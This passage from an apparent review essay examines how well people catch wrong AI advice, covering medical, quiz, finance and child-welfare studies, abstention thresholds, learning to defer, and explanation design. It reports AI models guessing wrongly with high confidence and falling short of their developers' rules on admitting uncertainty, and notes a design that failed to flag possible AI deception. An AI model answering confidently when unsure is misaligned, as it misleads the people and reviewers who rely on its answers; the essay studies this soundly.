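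Haste does not explain these errors, because consultations with visible advice lasted about 11% longer. The physicians also noticed little wrong, rating the assistant's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 on average. The assistant improved their results overall on the trial's main measure, which counted a case as correct if any of up to three diagnoses was right. The gain came in the hardest cases, while in the easiest quarter physicians did about eight points worse with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues defined the easy cases as those where unassisted physicians had done well, so the unassisted group's good luck would make the assistant look worse in this comparison. The result therefore does not establish that advice does harm where people don't need it.

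The listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The physicians also had no access to the reference works they would normally use to check a doubtful suggestion, so the trial is weak evidence of what they would catch in their own clinics.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the medical evidence up to August 2026 and concluded that the signs of harm came from smaller or non-randomised studies and did not establish how large or lasting the effects were. That conclusion is fair about the size of the harm, but the evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained professionals is more consistent. Studies with very different designs have found this effect in cockpits, mammography and written cases.

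### The cues people go by

A reviewer who cannot verify an answer directly has to judge it by other signs, such as how confident the AI seems or whether another system agrees. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied these signs at a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced competitors formed nine teams, and for each game a team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16 built by outside developers. On one type of question, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and a short explanation before giving its final answer.

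When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. Across all the questions that teams first answered correctly, they switched to an agent's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, but this figure understates over-reliance because it includes questions where the agents were also right.

A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what players said as they revised their answers. Teams followed agreement between the agents in 55% of the recorded decisions and their own knowledge in 35%. Following agreement always led to the right answer in these decisions, which helps to explain why players trusted it. But agreement also made some mistakes harder to undo. When a team was wrong and one agent shared its error, the team failed to switch to the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement is weaker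 evidence when systems tend to make the same mistakes, and the 16 agents drew on a handful of language models.

Confidence scores were a poor guide to whether an agent's answer was right. The few decisions based on them were right 52% of the time, and when people and agents disagreed, choosing the more confident agent's answer worked little better than chance. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question whose answer was Christ. The agents came from different developers, so a score of 90% from one may not have meant the same as 90% from another.

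Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether the team chose it. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). The best predictors of the team's choice were whether the explanation contained quotations (70%), how similar its meaning was to the question's (66%) and how many words it shared with the question (63%). Whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked among the top six for both.

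These results fit the worry that people mistake familiar-looking text for sound text. But a language model, not a person, scored understanding and coherence. If that model could tell which answers were right, its scores may partly reflect whether the answer was right rather than how good the explanation was, and players could not have used them in the same way. The study also can't show that quotations persuaded anyone, because explanations with quotations may have differed in other ways. Which explanations people prefer is also a separate question from whether explanations can help them catch errors.

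The players did become better judges of the agents as they saw each one succeed and fail over an evening. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later ones. They were less good at deciding when to stop an agent from answering other questions by itself. Teams could silence an agent that kept making mistakes, but 73% of the time they did so later than was best in hindsight. When they silenced one too early, they did so by about ten questions out of twenty and lost its later correct answers. A reviewer at work would have an even harder task, because they seldom learn the right answer a minute later.

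### Disliking AI is little protection

Evidence suggests that distrusting AI does surprisingly little to help people resist its errors. In November 2026, pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* reported research at City St George's, University of London, which found that an aversion to AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions. The researchers found negative attitudes alongside a conscious dependence on the technology.

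The work appears to build on two earlier experiments at the university. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another whether they would prefer a human or an AI adviser. Participants then played an investment game for real money over 32 or 26 rounds, with advice from a human or an AI. The researchers measured how much each person took the advice into account. Musso (2024) reported in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that people made similar use of human and AI advice, despite the well-known preference for human advisers.

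These experiments measured how much people used advice, not how well they picked out bad advice, so equal influence does not establish over-reliance. Someone who dislikes AI but follows it when it is right is behaving sensibly. The experiments do undermine the common practice of predicting whether people will follow AI from their opinion of it. A manager who surveys staff and finds them sceptical of a new system still knows very little about whether they will follow its advice.

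*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that used deliberately bad advice. Participants chose online between two virtual index funds and earned more for better choices. One fund was cheaper overall at every level of contribution, but this was not immediately obvious (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Participants decided alone or with help from a chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human adviser, and the researchers controlled whether the advice was correct or biased.

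The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. On these figures, advice would have to be right about 60% of the time before people were better off with it. Bad human advice also misled people, but significantly less.

The bank's chatbot was just as persuasive as the neutral one, even though participants learned that the bank had an interest in their choice. A disclosed conflict of interest is about as clear a reason to distrust advice as a reviewer could have, but it shows only that the advice might be biased. Even if distrust prompted them to check, participants would still have had to work out the cost of each fund to tell whether the advice was wrong.

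### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. A computer tool gives each report a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of the scores it displayed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown, and examines what the staff decided.

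Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. To some extent, they followed good scores and resisted bad ones, which the physicians in Madrid showed no sign of doing.

The study did not assign wrong scores at random, so reports with faulty scores may have differed in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged each displayed score by comparing it with the corrected score, which is itself only an estimate of a child's risk. A lower rate of agreement with wrong scores does not mean that staff caught most of them. But the staff were trained, were making consequential decisions in their own jobs, and did not know that anyone would later examine this fault. In those respects, the study is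 closer to ordinary review than any of the experiments.

They may have succeeded because they had information of their own. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and could look at the family's records themselves. A score that miscounted something in those records would clash with what they already knew. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had only the image to check the suggestion against, and the fund buyers had to do a calculation that few people would do unprompted.

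The quiz teams had also agreed on an answer before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two. The clinicians in the four medical studies described earlier also had a first answer to compare with the advice, and they seldom gave it up when it was right. Reviewers with no view of their own have less to defend, and may stop considering "I don't know" as a possible answer once the AI has supplied one.

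If staff in Allegheny County recognised wrong scores because they had independent information, that advantage will not extend to every kind of error. They could recognise a score built on faulty data because they could see better data. They would have had less evidence of an error if the tool had used the right data but weighed it badly, for instance by giving too little weight to a danger that leaves few traces in public records. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch wrong advice should therefore ask, for each kind of error it fears, what the reviewer will know that the AI does not.

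## Having the AI pass cases to a person

Reviewers often fail to notice the cases that need their judgement, so a designer might have the AI pick those cases out. The simplest way is *abstention*, in which the AI withholds its answer on cases it is likely to get wrong and leaves them to a person. Most systems answer nearly every question, which can stop people from admitting that they don't know the answer.

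### When the AI always has an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model giving the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

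In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recordings of its wrong answers. In that experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. One of these experiments reminded them of the payments before every question, with these results:

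| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payments, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of these points came from people declining fewer questions and 17 from people giving fewer right answers. Across the pooled unpaid groups, right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

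With payments, people asked for advice less often (on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3) and gave fewer wrong answers, but the AI still left them much worse off. Based on the figures in the table, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it. When the last experiment displayed the advice automatically instead of on request, the share of declined questions fell just as far, from 35% to 1% without payments and from 39% to 7% with them.

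Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone who expects an AI to know about films has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know" once it has offered an answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence of harm than of poor judgement. The researchers also note that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as often when the advice is usually right.

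At work, people who realise they don't know something often ask a colleague or go back to the file. An AI that answers every question removes this reason to check, even when its answer is a guess.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

To decide when to abstain, a system needs a score for how likely each answer is to be right. The score might be the model's stated confidence, or how often it gives the same answer across several attempts. The designer sets a threshold, and the AI passes any case that scores below it to a person. The share of cases the AI still answers is its *coverage*. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but also reduces coverage.

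The right threshold depends on how harmful errors are. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs w, and no answer is worth 0. If the AI has a chance p of being right, its answer is worth p − (1 − p)w on average, so it should answer only if

p > w/(1 + w).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%.

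When a person decides the cases that the AI passes over, the threshold also depends on how good that person is. Suppose that an AI assesses 1,000 insurance claims, with these results:

| AI's confidence | Claims | AI's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| 80–95% | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 60–80% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Under 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

A claims handler decides the claims that the AI passes over, and gets 15% of them wrong. The choice of threshold then has these effects:

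| Threshold | Claims passed to the handler | AI's errors | Handler's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| 60% | 50 | 51 | 7.5 | 58.5 |
| 80% | 150 | 26 | 22.5 | 48.5 |
| 95% | 400 | 6 | 60 | 66 |

The 80% threshold gives the fewest errors overall. A manager who looked only at the AI's errors would choose the 95% threshold, but the AI is better than the handler on claims where its confidence is between 80% and 95%, so passing those to the handler adds errors. Compared with the 60% threshold, the 80% threshold prevents ten more errors but requires the handler to make 100 more decisions.

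With the 80% threshold, about 95% of the decisions are right, compared with 92.4% for the AI alone and 85% for the handler alone. By contrast, people who review every answer from an AI that is more accurate than they are often make the results worse. Here, the handler does not decide the 850 claims the AI keeps, so the handler cannot change the AI's right answers on them to wrong ones.

### Learning to defer

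A threshold takes no account of which cases the person finds hard. *Learning to defer* is a way of training a system that does. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes a model that can either predict or say "PASS", in which case the person's answer becomes the final one. The training then minimises the errors of the whole system. If s is 1 when the model passes and 0 when it predicts, the loss on each case is

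(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss).

Simple abstention is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. When that loss varies, the system should pass a case to the person if they are more likely than the model to get it right, even if the model is fairly confident.

In the insurance example, suppose that the 50 claims with the lowest confidence are smudged forms, and the handler gets 60% of them wrong. Suppose also that 100 of the claims in the 80–95% band concern flood damage, which the handler used to specialise in and gets wrong only 2% of the time. With the 80% threshold, the AI would pass the smudged forms to the handler and keep the flood claims, for a total of 71 errors. A system that had learned these patterns would keep the smudged forms and pass on the flood claims, for a total of 60.

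One way to build such a system is to train the model first and then compare its confidence with the person's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) instead trains two functions together, a *classifier* that predicts the answer and a *rejector* that chooses between the classifier and the expert. Joint training lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the expert is weak, and the researchers expected this to help most when data or model capacity is limited. But the classifier may be poor at cases that normally go to the expert, so an organisation could not safely let it decide them when the expert is away.

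The method also needs examples of the person's decisions alongside the right answers, including enough of the person's mistakes to reveal a pattern. Few workplaces keep such records. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) tries to find where the expert goes wrong from as few examples as possible by choosing which ones to collect. Even good records can go out of date as a person gains practice, grows tired or leaves the job. Researchers are still working on this problem, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

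### Why confident errors get through

Both methods work only if something distinguishes the cases the AI gets wrong from those it gets right. In the insurance example, the AI's confidence is a good guide, and the 80% threshold sends 50 of its 76 errors to a person. If the confidence scores carried no information, sending the same number of claims to a person would catch only about 11 errors.

A system that scores well overall can still be confidently wrong about a particular kind of case. Suppose an insurer starts to receive forms that put the month before the day, and the AI misreads the dates with 99% confidence. These claims would reach the handler only if the confidence threshold were set above 99%, which would also send the handler many claims that the AI gets right. Shi and colleagues' routing rule failed on unsafe robot tasks for this reason.

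Learning to defer can overcome misplaced confidence if the training examples include similar cases that the AI got wrong and the person got right. But if the new form arrives after training, the system will treat it like the old forms, on which the AI did well, so it will leave those cases to the AI and the handler won't see them.

Adjusting the scores to match the AI's average accuracy does not solve this either. In the insurance example, the AI is right on 99% of the claims in its most confident band, as a high score should imply, but the band still contains six errors. To find them, the insurer needs evidence other than the AI's confidence, such as a second document or a random sample of claims that a person assesses independently.

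### How people respond to an AI that abstains

Abstention could also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 online participants who each made eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on all eight decisions and the other on six, showing "No advice available" for the remaining two. The researchers told the second group that the AI would give a recommendation when it judged its input beneficial.

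The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, for which both groups received advice. They classed 115 participants as experts based on their self-rated financial skills. Abstention raised the switching rate among these participants from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but that drop could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so the response seems to depend on whether people think they are experts.

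Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their own first choice was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later on. With abstention, the figures were 61% and 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing up recommendations, and self-rated experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimated the effect of this lower burden at only 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall difference of 15 points, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

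The advice may have annoyed people in the comparison group. Each decision had two good options. On two decisions, the AI recommended a particular good option to participants who had picked neither, and told those who had already picked one to switch to the other. Some participants were therefore told to change a good answer. This may have made self-rated experts less receptive, in which case the benefit came from leaving out pointless advice. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but with so few self-rated experts they could easily have missed one.

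The AI abstained at random, and all the advice it gave was correct. This let the researchers isolate people's reaction to abstention itself, but it also meant that accepting more advice could never do harm, so the experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people catch bad advice. If abstention also made self-rated experts more willing to accept wrong recommendations, it would raise the keep rate and lower the catch rate. Their confidence in the AI's recommendations did not measurably rise, which is mildly reassuring.

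The results suggest that organisations should test abstention separately on staff who consider themselves experts and staff who don't. A beginner who sees "No advice available" still has to make a decision they find difficult, but with less help.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often language models give a wrong answer when they could have declined. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. A rate of 50% means that the model answered wrongly on half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

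Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave October 2026 guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

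The published accuracy figures and net scores (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) make it possible to estimate what four of these models would do with 1,000 questions:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 580 | 45 | 375 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 650 | 175 | 175 |
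| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 790 | 120 | 90 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest guessing rate in the table but gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5, because it can answer more of the questions correctly. Its guesses are mostly good, since about 87% of its complete answers are right. If nobody follows up the questions a model declines, Fable is the best of the four unless a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

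The comparison changes if a person looks up every question the model did not fully answer. If they get 85% of those questions right, the final results would include about 95 errors with Argon and 134 with Fable. Argon would then be the better choice despite being less knowledgeable, although the person would have to look up 410 more questions to prevent about 39 errors.

A low guessing rate is not enough to recommend a model, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. A buyer also cannot assume that the rate will keep falling with newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on an earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate also depends on a model's settings. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.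 An organisation therefore needs to test the version and settings it will use, on its own kind of work, because the test measures recall of facts, which is a different task from judging a claim or a scan.

Scoring rules may help to explain why models guess. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones with equal weight, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital that needs a model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right should not expect a model tuned for either score to do so by default.

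### What developers ask of their models

In their published rules, leading developers do ask models to admit uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge when it is unsure or doesn't know, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

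This ranking puts abstaining above answering wrongly, but it does not set a threshold for when to abstain. A model's answer may turn out to be wrong, so the threshold should also depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. That varies with the use, and an employer is usually better placed than the developer to judge it.

Claude's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It also says that trust in a source should depend on how reliable the source is. The Model Spec asks models to support people's ties with others and not to foster emotional reliance on the assistant. These rules address some kinds of unhealthy dependence, but a reviewer who approves hundreds of good answers a day might endorse relying on the AI and still miss a wrong one.

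The rules describe what developers want their models to do, but the guessing rates suggest that the models often fall short. The comparison is imperfect because the hallucination rate does not separate hedged wrong answers from confident ones. Even so, an employer who needs a model to pass doubtful cases to a person should test whether it does.

### Treating unflagged cases as safe

Once an AI passes some cases to a person, people may assume that the rest are safe, which is partly reasonable. In the insurance example with the 80% threshold, the AI is wrong on about 3% of the claims it keeps, compared with 7.6% of all claims, so a handler has good reason to check the kept claims less closely.

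But the handler may cut back too far on checking the claims the AI decides. Suppose that before the insurer introduced abstention, the handler reviewed all 1,000 of the AI's decisions, caught 40% of its 76 errors and never overturned a right answer. About 46 errors remained. With abstention, the handler decides 150 claims alone and makes 22.5 errors, while the AI makes 26 errors on the other 850. If the handler still catches 40% of the AI's errors, the total falls to about 38. If the handler catches none, it rises to 48.5, slightly more than before. Abstention reduces errors in this example only if the handler catches more than about 11% of the AI's errors on unflagged claims.

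The handler's catch rate could well fall that far. The remaining errors are the ones the AI was most confident about, and they may look more convincing than those it passed to a person. The closest evidence is the breast-screening study, in which readers with the software missed more of the cancers it did not mark. The experiments on abstention have not measured this effect, so its size in other kinds of work is unknown.

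The danger is smaller if the handler was already catching few errors or was overturning many right answers. In that case the insurer may do better to let the AI decide the 850 claims without routine review, and to have people assess a random sample from scratch. It should then record those claims as decided by the AI, because a handler's signature would suggest that someone had checked each one.

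If the AI passes on a case by showing a doubtful answer with a low confidence score, the person has to resist an answer already on the screen, and the film experiments suggest that many people will not. Withholding the answer leaves the person to form their own view, which is safer when they can work out the answer unaided, but it loses useful information when the AI's best guess would have given them something to check.

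## Presenting advice so that it can be checked

An AI that abstains well still answers most cases, and for those the reviewer depends on what the designer has put on the screen. The design affects how much effort a check takes and how likely it is to expose an error, which are two of the terms in the cost-of-checking rule. It also affects how willing people are to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. If a design only makes them accept more advice, the keep rate rises and the catch rate falls, so the reviewer becomes a weaker safeguard even though average accuracy may improve.

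### Describing the situation or recommending an action

An AI can report only what it has detected, or it can also recommend what to do. The best-known case for reporting alone is Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Nine of its 27 pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing, but wrong information made them do worse than pilots with no aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who treated the wrong one could cause a stall.

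Wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and in icing conditions less familiar to the pilots. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be safer in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Later evidence on the two kinds of display is mixed. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), people chose which friendly unit should engage an enemy target. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy more when the aid recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. But an attempt to replicate the difference between the icing displays failed, and Manzey and colleagues found similar automation bias whether an aid did more or less of the work. One reason may be that a description often implies an action. A trained pilot who believes the tail has iced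 up already knows what to do. The officers of the Royal Majesty went wrong even though their display only showed them where they were.

Even correct recommendations can make later decisions worse. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, play full games with occasional help. In some games the software showed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only marked the moment as critical. Both kinds of help were better than none. Showing the move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. The researchers attribute this to reduced effort, though players who are shown a much stronger move than their own may also fail to see the plan behind it. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit from the marker alone, while weaker players got less.

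The chess advice was highly accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch errors. Marking critical moments also works only if the AI can identify them, much as abstention works only if it can identify doubtful answers. When there is no time to think, as when a pilot is on course for a mid-air collision, the person needs an instruction.

### Showing confidence for each case

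The confidence scores used to decide when an AI abstains can also be shown beside its answers. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid for icing. The half who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls than the half who knew only its overall reliability. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response did not work.

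That last result may not carry over to office work. A pilot soon sees whether a response is working, so a low score can prepare the pilot to change it. A clerk who wrongly refuses a claim may not find out for months, so a low score is useful only if it prompts a check before the decision.

People also respond to certainty scores that carry no information. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The researchers balanced the eight claims so that the AI's certainty did not predict whether it was right. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Before an organisation displays certainty scores, it should therefore test whether they separate right answers from wrong ones on its own cases.

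Agreement between parts of a system can have the same effect as a high score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a language model that was correct for 75% of them. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether these two verdicts agreed or not.

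Showing the extra verdicts raised the keep rate from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the catch rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants took agreement as a reason to accept the advice, but disagreement did not change their decisions, although the designers had hoped it would make people more cautious. Participants could not have known that agreement meant nothing in this study, and in many real systems it is meaningful. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what a conflict implies about the system's reliability, but they have not yet tested either idea.

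### When an explanation helps

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer. Suppose an AI is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and gives convincing explanations for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Then 855 right answers and 90 wrong ones have convincing explanations, so seeing one raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to only about 90.5%. It should therefore make a reviewer only slightly more willing to accept the answer.

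Now suppose that each explanation cites a line in the case file, and that the line supports the answer in 98% of the cases the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. A reviewer who looks up every line will find 88 that do not support the answer, and the AI is wrong in 70 of those cases. These explanations are valuable because the reviewer can test them against something outside the AI's own text.

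In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not they were right. But in five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) recounts. Many of their tasks were mazes, where following a marked route is much easier than finding one.

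The used-car experiment fits the first pattern. Half the participants saw a written explanation of the advice, which raised the keep rate from 69.9% to 74.6%. The catch rate went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Explanations still raised overall accuracy, because participants overruled the AI too often and the explanations reduced this. About two-thirds of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even the most accurate group, which saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts, was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

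Other formats have not protected people from wrong advice either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions led to more wrong decisions whether they were shown as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. When shown only the label, tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and lay people in 76%.

A radiology experiment is more favourable to explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and one or two scans per case. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of its five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification. Radiologists who saw the reasoning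 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gain was 5.0 points with the bare diagnosis and 2.5 points with the list. Only the gain with the reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors, but their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists repeated its diagnosis about 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound (91%). They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves, but they do not seem to have checked each step.

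The radiologists who saw the reasoning also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage of seeing the reasoning remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists.

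### Putting the evidence beside the advice

Reviewers can skip the explanation and look at the evidence if it is easy to reach. In the fact-checking experiment, participants could click to open two source documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Nearly two-thirds of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was on another site, and people followed the links to it between 10% and 28% of the time.

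Fact-checkers followed 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. People in the used-car experiment followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, so they were much worse at telling the two apart. Differences between the tasks probably contributed to this gap. A document can directly contradict a factual claim, but a photograph can't establish whether a price is fair. Fact-checkers who doubted a verdict could also ask for more research, which is easier than declaring the AI wrong.

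Explanations reduced how much people read. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Reading less did no measurable harm, since all three groups used about the same share of right verdicts and about the same share of wrong ones. But the explanations drew on the same two documents, and at work a reviewer who reads only the explanation will miss whatever it leaves out.

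Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved their decisions. It does show that people will read documents when doing so takes one click and a few minutes. The researchers had removed source information from the documents to avoid bias, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document came from a respectable source. Designers who include evidence should say where it came from.

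### Offering several candidate answers

Seeing only one answer can keep people from considering alternatives, so a designer might show two or more. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Online participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

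Most of the gain came on questions that the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Seeing the candidates did not make people worse on the model's errors, whereas it seems to have done so in Shi and colleagues' study, so Xu and colleagues' term for this pattern, "over-reliance", may be too strong. The candidates helped when they reduced the work of checking, for instance by giving people one hypothesis to look for in a long text, or an answer that was nearly right and easy to correct. On tedious questions, people tended to use the candidates as a shortcut.

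People also fixed on the first candidate and discounted the second, even when the second was right. The radiologists who were given five diagnoses also tended to choose the first. The right diagnosis was first on GPT-4's list in 65% of cases and somewhere on it in 80%, so in three of the 20 cases they could have found it lower down. Yet when the first diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own answer between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. The first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases, though, and the mistake may have been especially tempting in those cases.

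A list of candidates gives the reviewer more to read, but not necessarily a way to choose between them. It would probably work better if it named a finding that would tell them apart, such as a blood test result that should be high in one disease and normal in the other. None of these experiments tried that.

Xu and colleagues also tested a design that split each question into smaller ones and sent the doubtful parts to people. This helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. When given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This design can therefore hide the issue that needs human judgement.

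### Having the person answer first

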